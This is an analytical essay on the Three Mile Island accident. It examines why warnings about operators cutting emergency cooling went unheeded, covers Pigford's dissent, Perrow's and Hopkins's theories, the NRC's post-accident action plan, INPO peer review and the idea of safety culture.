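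Simulator experiments give a more favourable picture of the procedures, although the procedures do not fully cover every accident. Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Peter Lewis studied crews from two plants for the NRC in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994). They chose accidents that the procedures did not fully cover, and analysed 38 runs. As well as following the written steps, crews formed their own idea of what was happening, which helped them handle the parts the procedures had missed.

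This is a reason to keep teaching diagnosis even with symptom-based procedures. It does not show how much safer the procedures made the plants. Measuring that would require running comparable crews through the same accidents with the old and new versions, which nobody seems to have done on a large scale. The strongest argument for the changes is still that they directly addressed known causes of the 1979 accident. A crew with a boiling-margin meter and an instruction to keep the pumps on would have had to ignore both to repeat it.

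### Human factors reviews today

The NRC now reviews how a company designs for operators as well as the finished control room, as *Development of NUREG-0700, rev 3* explains. The NRC's *NUREG-0711, Rev. 2* divides the work into twelve elements, including studying operating experience, analysing operators' tasks, deciding what to automate, writing procedures and developing training. A company that follows it has to consider operators well before installing control panels. Revision 3, issued in November 2012, keeps most of the twelve-element structure.

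Reviewers check the displays and controls against the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, the current version of NUREG-0700. The guidelines cover physical and functional features, but not the electronics behind them or the structure of the room. The NRC has revised them three times since 1981, each time adding more for reviewers to check.

A long set of guidelines could bring back the problem the Commission complained about, because a designer might get every label and colour right and still produce a room that confuses people in an accident. The NRC's review method guards against this by also requiring a validation test, in which crews use the finished design to handle simulated events. This test examines whether people can do the job rather than whether the displays comply with guidelines, which is much closer to what the licence review of Unit 2 lacked.

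Many nuclear engineering organizations still leave interface problems until late in development, when changes usually cost too much, according to a Nuclear Engineering International article on human factors in reactor design. Owners of older plants tend to modernize control rooms in stages, so operators may have to use digital screens beside gauges from the 1970s. A new screen that works well on its own may not work well with the older equipment.

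## Why warnings were not acted on: attitudes, incentives or bad rules

Edward Frederick's complaint about the alarms at Unit 2 was one of several warnings before the accident that changed nothing. The Commission said these warnings lacked "closure". A safety question reaches closure when someone carries it through to a decision and the people who need that decision receive it. Before March 1979, engineers at the reactor's supplier, at another utility and at the NRC had recognized that a crew might turn off the emergency water during a small leak, but no operator at Unit 2 heard about it.

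The displacement claim predicts that people will fail to act on warnings like these because no rule requires them to. But people also fail to act on warnings because doing so is expensive, because nobody is in charge, or because they can't tell an important warning from hundreds of others.

### Problems that no rule required anyone to fix

The condensate polishers at Unit 2 were filters that cleaned the water on its way back to the steam generators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that they had caused problems for 18 months before the accident and that the utility had taken no effective steps to correct them. The polishers probably set off the accident, but the NRC's quality assurance requirements did not cover them because they were not labeled "safety-related."

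Metropolitan Edison did not go beyond these requirements. It did not track recurring problems in unlabelled equipment, and it did no quality assurance review of the radiation monitors, the mechanisms that move the control rods, or the relief valve. The NRC required less review by people outside the chain of management than is normal in other safety-critical industries.

The plant also met the NRC's testing requirements for the charcoal filters that should have caught radioactive iodine, but the filters did not work as designed. The utility ran them continuously instead of saving them for an emergency, so they had lost some of their capacity by 28 March. The NRC had waived the required test for the filters in one building and had never required a test for those in another. Little harm followed, since only 13 to 17 curies of iodine escaped while 7.5 million stayed in the primary system, according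 to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

These cases show that the utility often did no more than the NRC required, but they don't establish why. On 3 November 1978 a mechanic who thought he was turning on a light tripped a switch on the polishers' control panel and shut down the whole plant. Shutdowns cost a utility money, so Metropolitan Edison had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to deal with the polishers, but it only put a guard on the switch. The company may simply have been bad at fixing problems, whatever it thought about regulations.

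The utility was also slow to learn from other plants. The analysts who screened reports of events elsewhere had no nuclear background and no instructions on how to screen them. They sometimes took several months to pass on a summary, and the person responsible in the training department often took several more months to read it. The department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. Employees had no group to take their concerns to, which may be part of the reason Frederick's complaint was not acted on.

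### The warnings from 1977 to 1979

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1977 | A relief valve sticks open at Davis-Besse and the crew cuts back the emergency water | Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigate, but neither tells other utilities what operators should do |
| 1 November 1977 | Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, asks colleagues whether customers need clearer guidance on the pumps | A colleague replies that the crew acted as its training required |
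| 10 January 1978 | Thomas Novak, an NRC branch chief, warns that a misleading water level could lead operators to stop the pumps | The NRC does not notify utilities |
| 9 February 1978 | Bert Dunn, who managed emergency cooling analysis at Babcock & Wilcox, proposes new instructions for operators | The proposal stalls inside the company |
| April 1978 | Babcock & Wilcox receives Carlyle Michelson's analysis of small leaks | The company replies nine months later and tells no customers |
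| 22 March 1979 | James Creswell, an NRC inspector, takes his concerns about Davis-Besse to two NRC commissioners | The accident happens six days later |

The Davis-Besse incident did no serious damage, partly because the plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power. Dunn wrote that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have come out of the water. He wanted operators to leave the pumps running until the water in the primary system was safely below boiling, which is close to the rule the industry adopted after the Three Mile Island accident.

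The Commission found that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it. A safety concern delayed it. Donald Hallman, a manager in the department that dealt with operating plants, worried that leaving the pumps on could fill the system completely with water. On 3 August 1978 he asked another department to settle the question, and he still had no written answer when the accident happened. None of these engineers seems to have argued that the instructions were unnecessary because no regulation called for them.

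The reply to Kelly fits the displacement claim better. His colleague judged the crew against its training, but Kelly was asking whether the training was right. Toledo Edison, the utility that ran Davis-Besse, similarly told the NRC that the operators' actions had been timely and proper. That was probably true by the standards of the time, and it gave the reader no reason to ask more.

Babcock & Wilcox may also have broken a rule. A 1977 regulation required suppliers to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, and in 1980 the NRC proposed fining the company $100,000 for not reporting this problem. Some of what looks like too much faith in compliance was a failure to comply, as with Metropolitan Edison's violations at the plant.

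Michelson's analysis also reached the NRC and its standing committee of outside experts, but had no more effect on the utilities. Novak's memorandum went to staff who reviewed licence applications, while a different division dealt with plants already running. A reviewer could therefore have raised the problem with a company building a reactor, but the operators of running plants would not have heard about it.

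Creswell had pursued his concerns for more than a year when he met NRC commissioners Peter Bradford and John Ahearne six days before the accident. His concerns were broader than the stuck valve, so even a quick response might not have included the one instruction that Unit 2's crew needed. A written notice would also have needed more than six days to get through Metropolitan Edison's screening.

### Nine stuck valves

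The most straightforward warning was that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox's plants before the accident, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The company did not tell its customers about these failures or stress them in its own training.

The company's reactors had run for roughly 30 reactor-years by then, so a valve had stuck open about 0.3 times per reactor-year. With nine reactors in service, that meant about 2.7 failures a year. If the failures were independent and the rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one more within a year was 93 per cent (1 − e^(−2.7)).

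None of the nine failures damaged a core, which may have been reassuring, but nine is a small sample. If each failure has a chance *p* of damaging the core, the chance of nine harmless ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^9, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 0.28. The record was therefore compatible with a more than one in four chance of core damage each time a valve stuck, although the true figure was probably much lower.

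A utility with one or two reactors would have seen at most one or two of these failures, but Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC could count them across plants. In January 1979, two months before the accident, GAO advised the NRC on how to make better use of the reports it received about unplanned events. Pigford, in *Supplemental View*, complained that the agency had no effective system for evaluating data from operating plants.

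### Questions without a deadline

The NRC kept a list of "generic" safety questions, which it could leave unresolved while it continued to license plants. The list had 133 issues in January 1978, and a year later the NRC identified 17 as the important unresolved ones. These included cracked pipes, steam generator tubes and a total loss of electrical power. None of the 17 concerned operators misreading a small leak, the problem raised in the warnings of 1977 and 1978.

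The Commission found 14 unresolved items in Unit 2's licence file. The number alone is weak evidence that the plant was dangerous, because an open item can be a minor test or a late document. But an applicant has a strong reason to answer the NRC's questions while it is waiting for a licence, and much of that reason disappears once the plant is running. The NRC can still order a shutdown, but that is a drastic response to an unanswered question.

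### Pigford's objections

Pigford signed the report but thought its call for changed attitudes misstated the problem. He wrote that the Commission had not examined attitudes directly and could not have. It could draw valid conclusions only from what people did, such as which problems they addressed and which regulations they issued or obeyed.

He added that even if someone could measure attitudes, it was not clear how a rule or reorganization would change them. He preferred to treat attitudes as symptoms of "the forces at work in the systems" and to change those forces instead.

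Pigford was partly right about the evidence. The Commission's lawyers had asked officials under oath what they used to think, and Roger Mattson had testified at length about the NRC's mindset. But Mattson was speaking after the accident, when everyone knew which assumption had been wrong. A mindset shared by the whole agency is also a fairly comfortable explanation for its staff, because nobody in particular has to take the blame.

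The unanswered memoranda are better evidence than this testimony because they predate the accident. They also meet Pigford's own standard, since they show what people did or failed to do. His objection therefore does little to weaken the finding that warnings went unheeded, and mainly affects the Commission's explanation of why.

His alternative explanation was that the NRC taught companies merely to comply. He blamed its technically unreasonable rules and its reluctance to give credit for safety innovations. A utility that thought of a better safety measure would still have to satisfy the old requirement, and would risk a long review of the new measure. The cheapest course was to do only what the rule required. Engineers who spend years following rules that make no technical sense to them may also stop asking what any of the rules are for.

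The NRC could well discourage innovation, and unreasonable rules could well distract a plant's staff, but Pigford named no example of either at Unit 2. His account is also partly about attitudes, because he inferred from the rules that companies had learned merely to comply. He had no more direct access to their thinking than the other commissioners did.

Pigford discussed only one disputed proposal at any length, and it does little to support his case. In 1978 the NRC proposed a guide calling for plant instruments with a wider range, and the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, objected. Pigford thought that the Commission had not given a balanced account of these objections and that the proposal seemed to lack a technical basis. During the accident, several of Unit 2's instruments went off scale. Pigford replied that the instruments had enough range for diagnosis and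 that the displays showed only part of it, but he conceded that a wider range might have helped people assess the damage later. The industry had resisted a proposal that would have been of some use, so its complaints do not reliably show which rules were unreasonable.

His broader list of the NRC's faults explains the lost warnings better. The agency had no numerical safety goals and could not prioritize issues by risk, so it spent too much effort on ones that barely affected the public. Too few of its staff had designed or run the equipment they regulated, and too few understood how the parts of a plant worked together. An adversarial process discouraged the NRC and the industry from exchanging technical information. Staff in such an agency would receive Novak's memorandum among many less important ones and have no agreed way to rank them.

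Pigford also objected to extending the findings to the whole industry. As far as he knew, the Commission had sought evidence on these issues from only one company unconnected with Unit 2, and had asked it only about an incident at Beznau in Switzerland. In August 1974, a relief valve had stuck open at a Westinghouse-built reactor there, and the crew had closed the block valve within a few minutes. Westinghouse had not told the NRC about the incident and was not required to. The incident is some evidence that information was poorly shared outside Babcock & Wilcox too, but also that a crew could handle the problem.

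Pigford had a similar complaint about the staff report on the NRC. It quoted an agency official who questioned how well anyone understood the larger reactors, but the staff had not asked the companies that designed them. Pigford obtained statements from an NRC research director and two unconnected reactor companies, and he explained that designers had made reactors bigger largely by adding fuel assemblies. The deadline had also left the commissioners little time to check the staff reports, some of which were still unfinished.

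These criticisms of what the Commission inferred about other utilities are fair, but they apply less to the evidence on warnings, which came from a reactor supplier, two utilities other than Metropolitan Edison, and the NRC. The NRC's failure to pass on what it knew affected every plant with a similar reactor.

In his summary, Pigford said the system lacked an effective way to learn from plant experience, adopt current technology and train enough competent people. The first failing is nearly the same as a lack of closure. He and the rest of the Commission agreed fairly closely on what had happened and disagreed mainly about whether a change of attitude could be the remedy.

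### What it cost to act

Money is an obvious candidate for one of Pigford's "forces", and the Commission reported several financial disincentives to safety. In recommendation B.6 it noted that the state agencies that set electricity prices could discourage new safety measures by delaying or refusing permission for utilities to recover the cost from customers. It asked these agencies to consider safety explicitly when setting prices.

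Price regulation may also have affected which measures utilities chose. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a regulated company can profit from buying more equipment than it needs if its permitted return on investment is higher than its cost of capital. Spending on instructors and procedures earns no such return. If this applied to Metropolitan Edison, it would help explain, without relying on mindsets, why a company might care more about hardware than training.

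The Commission suggested in finding G.6 that two-step licensing could compromise safety, because a utility had already spent so much on a plant by the time it applied for a license to operate it. Pigford replied that applicants described the major safety features well enough at the first step, and that the years before the second gave everyone time to use new technology and experience. Both arguments are plausible, since new information becomes available during the delay but is more expensive to use once so much has been spent on the plant.

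The penalties for breaking the rules were small compared with the cost of a shutdown. By the lowest estimate that the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island published, replacement electricity would cost $678 million if Unit 2 restarted in January 1983, or about half a million dollars a day. The NRC proposed a fine of $155,000, which would cover roughly seven and a half hours of replacement electricity. A utility that compared only these two figures would rather pay the fine than shut down for a day to look for a fault.

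The industry's rapid growth was another economic force. Walker's history *Three Mile Island* describes how General Electric agreed in 1963 to supply the complete Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. The buyer belonged to General Public Utilities, which also owned Metropolitan Edison. General Electric expected to lose money on the contract but hoped to stimulate demand, and a surge of orders followed later in the decade. Utilities could therefore buy reactors faster than they could train people who understood them. Unit 2 was not bought under such a contract, but the owner's engineering subsidiary was responsible for its design and admitted that it lacked the staff or expertise for parts of the job.

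Cost is a weaker explanation for the failure to act on the warnings. Babcock & Wilcox could have sent Dunn's instructions to its customers for the price of a few letters, and the customers could have followed them without shutting down a reactor or buying equipment. The company might have feared that a letter would hurt sales or invite lawsuits, but the surviving records of its internal arguments are about whether the advice was technically correct.

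The NRC had even less financial reason to keep quiet, because silence would not have saved it anything. But it also had little to lose by staying silent. After the accident, General Public Utilities sued the government for about $4 billion for failing to pass on what it knew about Davis-Besse. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 1984 because the law protects agencies from liability for decisions left to their discretion.

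### Management and public accountability

In January 1980 Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer whom the NRC had hired to lead its own inquiry, reported that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were in management. He described the NRC as "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". The history of Novak's memorandum closely fits that description. Some of the NRC's staff understood the danger, and the agency had the authority to notify every utility, but no one had the job of making sure the utilities were told what the staff knew.

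GAO reached a related conclusion in its January 1980 report on the NRC's first five years, subtitled *More Aggressive Leadership Needed*. Its later comparison of eight accident investigations, which showed how much the NRC had already known, also supports this conclusion. The investigations' broad agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they relied on many of the same witnesses and documents.

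Management is easier to change than attitudes. In 1979 the NRC set up an office to analyse experience from operating plants, with Michelson as its first director. The Commission and Rogovin both wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. In 1980 President Carter kept the commissioners but gave the chairman more power.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader was not satisfied with this kind of reorganization. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he complained that the Commission had treated the NRC's structure as more important than its accountability to the public. He said the Commission had neglected citizens' access to the NRC's decisions, funding for members of the public who take part in hearings, and protection for whistleblowers.

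Nader overstated this a little. The Commission proposed an office of hearing counsel that would try to make sure licensing hearings resolved important safety issues, although the office would have been another part of the agency. Congress had already given nuclear workers some protection against retaliation in 1978. That protection would not have helped Dunn or Michelson much, because their problem was that the people they wrote to did too little.

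Better public access might have helped if the memoranda had been public. In January 1979 Creswell asked the NRC to pass his concerns to the boards holding hearings on similar plants. An opponent of one of those plants would have had strong reason to demand an answer and, unlike a busy manager, could have asked again at the next hearing. But most of the warnings were in internal files, so outsiders did not know to ask about them.

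Nader also wanted a moratorium on new plants until the industry and the NRC had made the fundamental changes that the Commission called for. He wrote that a majority of commissioners had generally favoured a halt to construction but could not agree on the conditions. Pigford recorded a final vote of eight to four against. According to Nader, Kemeny dismissed the idea because regulators would declare the conditions met and the moratorium would end. If so, Kemeny was applying the Commission's finding to its own proposals, since the conditions would have been more requirements that the NRC could treat as met without much change in how anyone worked.

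### Perrow's normal accidents and Hopkins's reply

Nader thought the Commission had separated people from equipment too sharply, because some technologies place unrealistic demands on the people who run them. The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more general version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), with Three Mile Island as his main example.

Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to accidents that good management cannot entirely prevent. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A reactor has both properties, so small failures will sometimes combine into a serious accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature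 of the system, not because they are frequent.

He was also sceptical about warnings. After an accident, investigators search the files and find the memorandum that predicted it, but before the accident it was one of many. Suppose a regulator receives 3,000 reports a year, ten of which contain an important warning. If fairly good reviewers flag nine of those ten and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest, they will flag about 159 reports, of which only about one in 18 will matter.

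The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins replied to Perrow in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), arguing that management failures, particularly in communicating information, explain the accident and many other disasters perfectly well. Perrow had partly wanted to stop people blaming operators, and Hopkins pointed out that a management explanation does this equally well.

Hopkins is more convincing than Perrow about this accident. The reactor supplier and the NRC had both investigated an almost identical sequence at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier, so the interaction could have been foreseen. There were also fairly few equipment failures. Perrow's point about false alarms applies to raw event reports, but Dunn, Michelson and Novak had already singled out one danger and explained how it worked, and Dunn had also written the remedy.

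Perrow's theory is more convincing about the control room, where the crew had to make sense of misleading readings within minutes. It may also be right about future accidents, since passing on every known warning would not prevent an accident caused by a combination of failures that nobody had noticed. A management explanation needs more evidence than a message that a manager failed to pass on. Investigators can find such a message after almost any accident, so it is not enough to show that better management would have prevented the accident.

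### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about which warnings people will act on.

| Explanation | Warnings most likely to get a response |
|---|---|
| Compliance took the place of safety | Those that concern a written requirement |
| Financial disincentives | Those that are cheap to act on |
| Unreasonable rules | Those sent to companies with fewer arbitrary rules to follow |
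| Poor management | Those that are some particular person's job |
| Complexity | None reliably, because their importance is clear only afterwards |

The warnings in 1977 and 1978 would have cost little to act on but got no useful response, which counts against the financial explanation. They fit the displacement claim and the management explanation equally well, because they did not concern any specific requirement on how operators should use the pumps, and no one in particular was responsible for dealing with them.

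Comparing Dunn's warning with another from Babcock & Wilcox, also about small leaks, helps a little to explain why his was not acted on. In April 1978 the company told the NRC that a small break in one particular section of pipe could put its reactors outside the regulatory cooling limits. Within weeks, the NRC and the utilities agreed on changes to operating procedures. During the same months, Dunn's warning, which described no breach of a numerical limit, was stuck between two departments.

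The displacement claim predicts this kind of difference. The difference also suggests that the management explanation is compatible with that claim, because requirements determine who is responsible for a problem. A licensing department has to respond to a calculation that exceeds a legal limit, but no department was responsible for responding to a warning about how operators might behave. One pair of warnings can't settle the matter, and the two differed in other ways. For instance, the first came with a definite calculation, while Dunn's advice raised a technical objection that someone had to resolve.

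The response was quick, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that Metropolitan Edison had misinterpreted a 1978 Babcock & Wilcox analysis of a small break, apparently of this kind, and had written the mistake into its emergency procedure.

A better test would use many more warnings from the files of the NRC and the reactor suppliers. Engineers would rate how serious each one was from the information available at the time, leaving out any about stuck relief valves because everyone now knows that one contributed to the accident. Researchers could then compare how long equally serious warnings waited for a response, depending on whether they involved a requirement, what they would cost to fix and whether anyone was responsible for them. Nobody seems to have done this. Testing Pigford's explanation would also require comparing companies or countries with different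 kinds of rules, since every American utility worked under the NRC's.

A later failure at the Salem plant in New Jersey provides some evidence on whether changed attitudes are enough. On 25 February 1983, the automatic system that should have shut down a reactor there failed because two circuit breakers did not open. The operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. The same breakers had failed three days earlier without anyone at the plant realizing it, and the utility had not followed maintenance advice that Westinghouse issued in 1974.

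By 1983 every utility in the country had reason to take such advice seriously, so the failure at Salem supports Pigford's view that the industry needed a reliable mechanism more than a change in attitude. The failure was also an example of a generic problem, that of reactors failing to shut down when they should. An adviser to the NRC's predecessor had raised the problem in 1969, and the NRC adopted a rule on it in 1984.

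## Standards above the regulations: industry peer review and safety culture

The Commission asked both the regulator and the industry to provide the reliable mechanism that Pigford wanted. It recommended that the regulator prescribe strict standards. In recommendation B.1, it also called on the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" for management, quality assurance and operating practice, and to have someone independent evaluate each plant against them.

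Stricter rules were an awkward response to the Commission's finding that regulatory compliance had been mistaken for safety. Self-regulation was also an odd choice, given the poor attitudes the Commission had described at the utilities.

The Commission's position makes sense if regulations and industry standards do different jobs. The NRC must be able to enforce a regulation against every utility and defend it in a hearing, so regulations tend to set a minimum. An industry standard can describe what the best plants do, and the industry can raise it as soon as one of them does better. An inspector had no rule to cite against the dozens of alarms lit at Unit 2 during normal operation, but an experienced operator visiting from another plant could have told the managers that there were far too many.

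A plant can treat an industry standard of excellence as another requirement to meet, and prepare for an industry evaluation the way it would for an NRC inspection. Industry evaluation improves on compliance only if the evaluators notice things that are not on their list and the plant's managers care about more than the grade.

### What Carter and the NRC accepted

On 7 December 1979, President Carter said in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions* (Carter, 1979) that he agreed fully with the recommendations, which he counted as 44, and asked federal agencies to carry out virtually all of them. He put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of emergency planning outside the plants and told the NRC to place resident inspectors faster. He called on the utilities to develop better standards, train their operators properly and modernize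 their control rooms. According to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, he also asked Congress for an extra $65 million, including $49 million for the NRC.

Carter refused a long moratorium on new plants. The revolution in Iran had made oil scarce and expensive, and he said each nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels a day. He did support the licensing pause the NRC had already announced, as long as it lasted no more than six months.

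The most controversial recommendation, according to Physics Today, was to replace the five-member commission that ran the NRC with a single administrator, whom the President would choose from outside the agency and could dismiss at will. Four of the five NRC commissioners opposed the idea, according to the NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989). Carter instead proposed a stronger chairman and sent Congress an amended version of the plan in May (Carter, 1980). Under the plan, which became law, the chairman acts as chief executive and takes charge in an emergency, while the five commissioners together keep control of policy, rules and formal decisions.

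In 1988 the Senate passed a bill for a single administrator, but the House did not act on it. Five commissioners still head the agency. A single administrator would have made it clearer who was responsible when a warning did not reach the right people. But a president who wanted a more lenient regulator would have had to replace only one person.

The Commission also wanted a permanent oversight committee of up to 15 people to report every year on how well the NRC and the industry were resolving safety problems. Carter set up such a committee in March 1980 under Bruce Babbitt, one of the Kemeny commissioners. It reported on reactor licensing in July 1981 and then ceased to exist. In 1985 Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had studied the question for the NRC at Congress's request, recommended a statutory office of nuclear safety whose director would report directly to the five commissioners.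 The NRC adopted many of the laboratory's smaller suggestions but decided that its existing office for analysing plant experience was independent enough. That office reported to the agency's top manager, so it was a poor substitute for the outside body the Commission wanted.

### An action plan with 369 items

The NRC combined the recommendations of the Commission and other investigators into one action plan, NUREG-0660, in May 1980. It sent utilities a shorter list, NUREG-0737, that November. Darrell Eisenhut, the NRC's director of licensing, wrote in the covering letter that the shorter list contained the items approved for use at reactors.

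The NRC later counted 369 items in the action plan, classing 83 as licensing issues and 286 as generic safety issues.

| Outcome | Number of safety issues |
|---|---|
| Handled through NUREG-0737 | 84 |
| Resolved with some other regulatory product | 66 |
| Resolved without one | 69 |
| Covered by another issue | 46 |
| Dropped | 21 |

A little over half of the safety issues led to a requirement or some other regulatory product, such as a rule or guide. The count probably understates the work for utilities, because a single item could contain several requirements.

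The Commission had complained that the industry was preoccupied with voluminous regulations, and the government responded with a great many more. This was partly unavoidable, because operators needed a boiling-margin meter and better procedures, and some utilities would not have paid for them voluntarily. But in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), the political scientists Elizabeth Nichols and Wildavsky argued that adding safety devices does not necessarily make a plant safer, because each new device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new hazards. Their warning applies best to hardware. Many items in the action plan concerned training, procedures and staffing, which take up people's time but are less likely to cause problems elsewhere in the plant.

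Penalties also grew. The NRC fined reactor owners four times in 1977, for a total of $58,000, and 52 times in 1987, for a total of $3,585,500. The average fine rose from $14,500 to about $69,000. All the fines of 1987 would have paid for only about a week of replacement electricity for Unit 2 at 1979 prices.

The change in what the NRC inspected matters more for the Commission's finding. Before the accident, an inspector could finish an inspection of Unit 2 without looking at any equipment. By 1989 the agency had ten kinds of team inspection. In one, engineers examined the design, maintenance, testing and operation of a single safety system. In another, members of the US Army Special Forces tested a plant's physical security. From 1980, under its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, the NRC also graded each plant about every 15 months in seven areas, including maintenance and engineering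 support, and discussed the results with the plant's managers at a public meeting. Inspectors were now assessing how well a plant worked in addition to whether it met the rules.

Critics thought the NRC was still too weak. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, takes its title from the 1987 complaint of an NRC official who believed the agency had given in to industry pressure. The group also quoted an NRC commissioner's 1985 remark that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50 per cent. With roughly 100 reactors running, this implies a rate of ln 2 / 2,000, or about 0.00035 per reactor-year, the same as the best estimate the Commission's staff had used for accidents before 1979. If the NRC's estimate was right, the new requirements had not yet reduced the risk much.

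No severe accident happened in those twenty years. This does not refute the estimate, since it gave an even chance of that outcome.

### How INPO works

The utilities announced INPO before the Commission had finished its work. Jack Devanney, a pro-nuclear writer who thinks INPO's inspectors are far better than the NRC's, traces INPO's origin to the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents. The act made every reactor owner contribute to the damages from an accident at any reactor, so each owner had a financial interest in how the others ran theirs.

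The incentive was fairly small at the time. In 1979 an owner's maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor, about the cost of replacing Unit 2's electricity for ten days. The maximum has since risen to more than $150 million. The utilities probably had more to fear from the public and the government, who might close everyone's plants after a second accident. They also wanted to avoid closer supervision. The National Academies reported that in the early 1980s the NRC considered stricter regulation of how utilities organized and managed their plants, while the industry was setting up its own bodies to do this work.

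INPO evaluates each plant roughly every two years. A team of about twenty people, including staff on loan from other utilities, spends around two weeks on site. Team members watch people work, interview them and compare what they see with INPO's written objectives and with good practice elsewhere. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

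INPO cannot fine a utility or revoke its licence, so its influence depends mostly on embarrassment and insurance costs. Utility chief executives meet every year and learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. Devanney notes that membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

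Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first in-depth account of this system and judged it a surprising success. Rees called it communitarian regulation, in which members share a view of how a responsible operator behaves and put pressure on any company that falls short. The title refers to the risk that a utility with an excellent plant could still lose its business because of an accident at another company's plant.

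The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania severely tested that pressure. INPO had criticized the plant for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January, INPO told the company's board that the plant was badly mismanaged and that its corporate leadership had to change. The chief executive and the president soon left.

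An NRC inspector could not easily have demanded new leadership at a utility, because no regulation covers a chief executive's competence. INPO could judge much more than compliance, but the managers had put up with its criticism for years and gave way only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO seems to work best when it has a strong regulator behind it, a small membership, members who would all suffer if one had an accident, and an insurer that cares about the results. Those conditions also matter for recent proposals to create a similar body for AI developers.

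INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, although the NRC can read them. Plant staff are likely to be more candid when their comments won't be published, and chief executives have less reason to argue over every criticism. But the public cannot tell whether a plant has a poor grade or whether INPO is too lenient. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group founded by Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them, partly because INPO might otherwise stop sharing them. Nader's complaint about accountability therefore applies more strongly to INPO than to the NRC, which publishes its inspection reports.

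INPO's supporters often cite the industry's accident record. An opinion piece from Northwood University calls that record perfect since INPO's creation, with no nuclear accidents since Three Mile Island. The record is good, but it is only mild evidence that safety improved, and the NRC's new requirements could explain an improvement as well as INPO could. American reactors ran for about 400 reactor-years up to March 1979, with one such accident, and have since run for roughly 4,600 with none. If the risk per reactor-year had stayed the same and exactly one accident was going to happen, the chance of its falling in the first 400 of those 5,000 reactor-years would be 8 per cent. The fall in automatic shutdowns is better evidence, because there were many more of them to count, but it too had several causes.

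### What safety culture means

The Commission had asked for changed attitudes without defining the attitude it wanted. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) named it "safety culture". *Safety Culture* (1991), by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisers, defines it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues at a plant receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority.

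Safety culture differs from compliance because problems get attention according to their significance, whether or not a rule mentions them. The unlabelled relief valve at Unit 2 is an obvious example. The IAEA's advisers still expected staff to follow procedures, but they thought good practices were not enough "if applied mechanically".

Safety culture also requires more than good intentions. The crew at Unit 2 meant well when they cut back the emergency water. Under the IAEA's definition, safety culture depends on managers providing training, enough experienced staff and clear responsibilities, and being ready to respond when someone asks an awkward question. Bert Dunn had the right attitude at Babcock & Wilcox, but the company was not organized to act on what he wrote.

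The advisers expected almost every organization to say of safety culture that "this is what we do already." They therefore looked for visible evidence of attitudes, such as how a company handles rewards, audits and past mistakes, and drew up questions that organizations could use to examine themselves. They did not want anyone to treat the questions as a yes/no checklist, but that is hard to prevent, because a manager who must demonstrate a good culture will want to know which answers count.

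The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (June 2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviour that result from a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". The words "competing goals" make this definition a little easier to test than the IAEA's. The NRC explained that the traits of a good culture matter most when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. An observer can learn more from what a plant does when a repair would delay its restart than from a safety poster.

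The NRC's policy statement on safety culture is not a regulation, and companies decide how to apply it. This is a weakness if a company does not care about safety, but a binding rule would also be flawed, because inspectors can't measure commitment directly. They would have to ask for evidence such as surveys, training records and signed declarations, and compliance would then depend on those documents.

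### Whether culture and autonomy go with better performance

In *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (1988), the management researcher Alfred Marcus studied how nuclear plants responded to safety review requirements introduced after Three Mile Island. Plants had to set up groups to examine their own operations independently, much as the Commission had recommended in B.2. Some did what the NRC specified and little more, which Marcus called a rule-bound response. Others kept more autonomy and adapted the idea to their own organizations. Marcus compared these responses with the plants' safety records.

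Plants with poor earlier records tended to respond in the rule-bound way and continued to perform poorly, while those with good records tended to keep their autonomy and continued to perform well. This is the closest that research on the industry's response to the accident comes to a direct test of the displacement claim, because all the plants faced similar requirements and differed in how they treated them.

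The result could arise even if the type of response had no effect. Suppose there are 20 well-run plants with two serious errors a year each and 20 badly run ones with six. If 15 of the well-run plants and five of the badly run ones choose autonomy, the autonomous group averages three errors a year and the rule-bound group averages five. The gap comes entirely from which plants choose which response. Marcus took account of earlier safety records, which reduces this problem, but a past record is only a rough measure of how well a plant is run.

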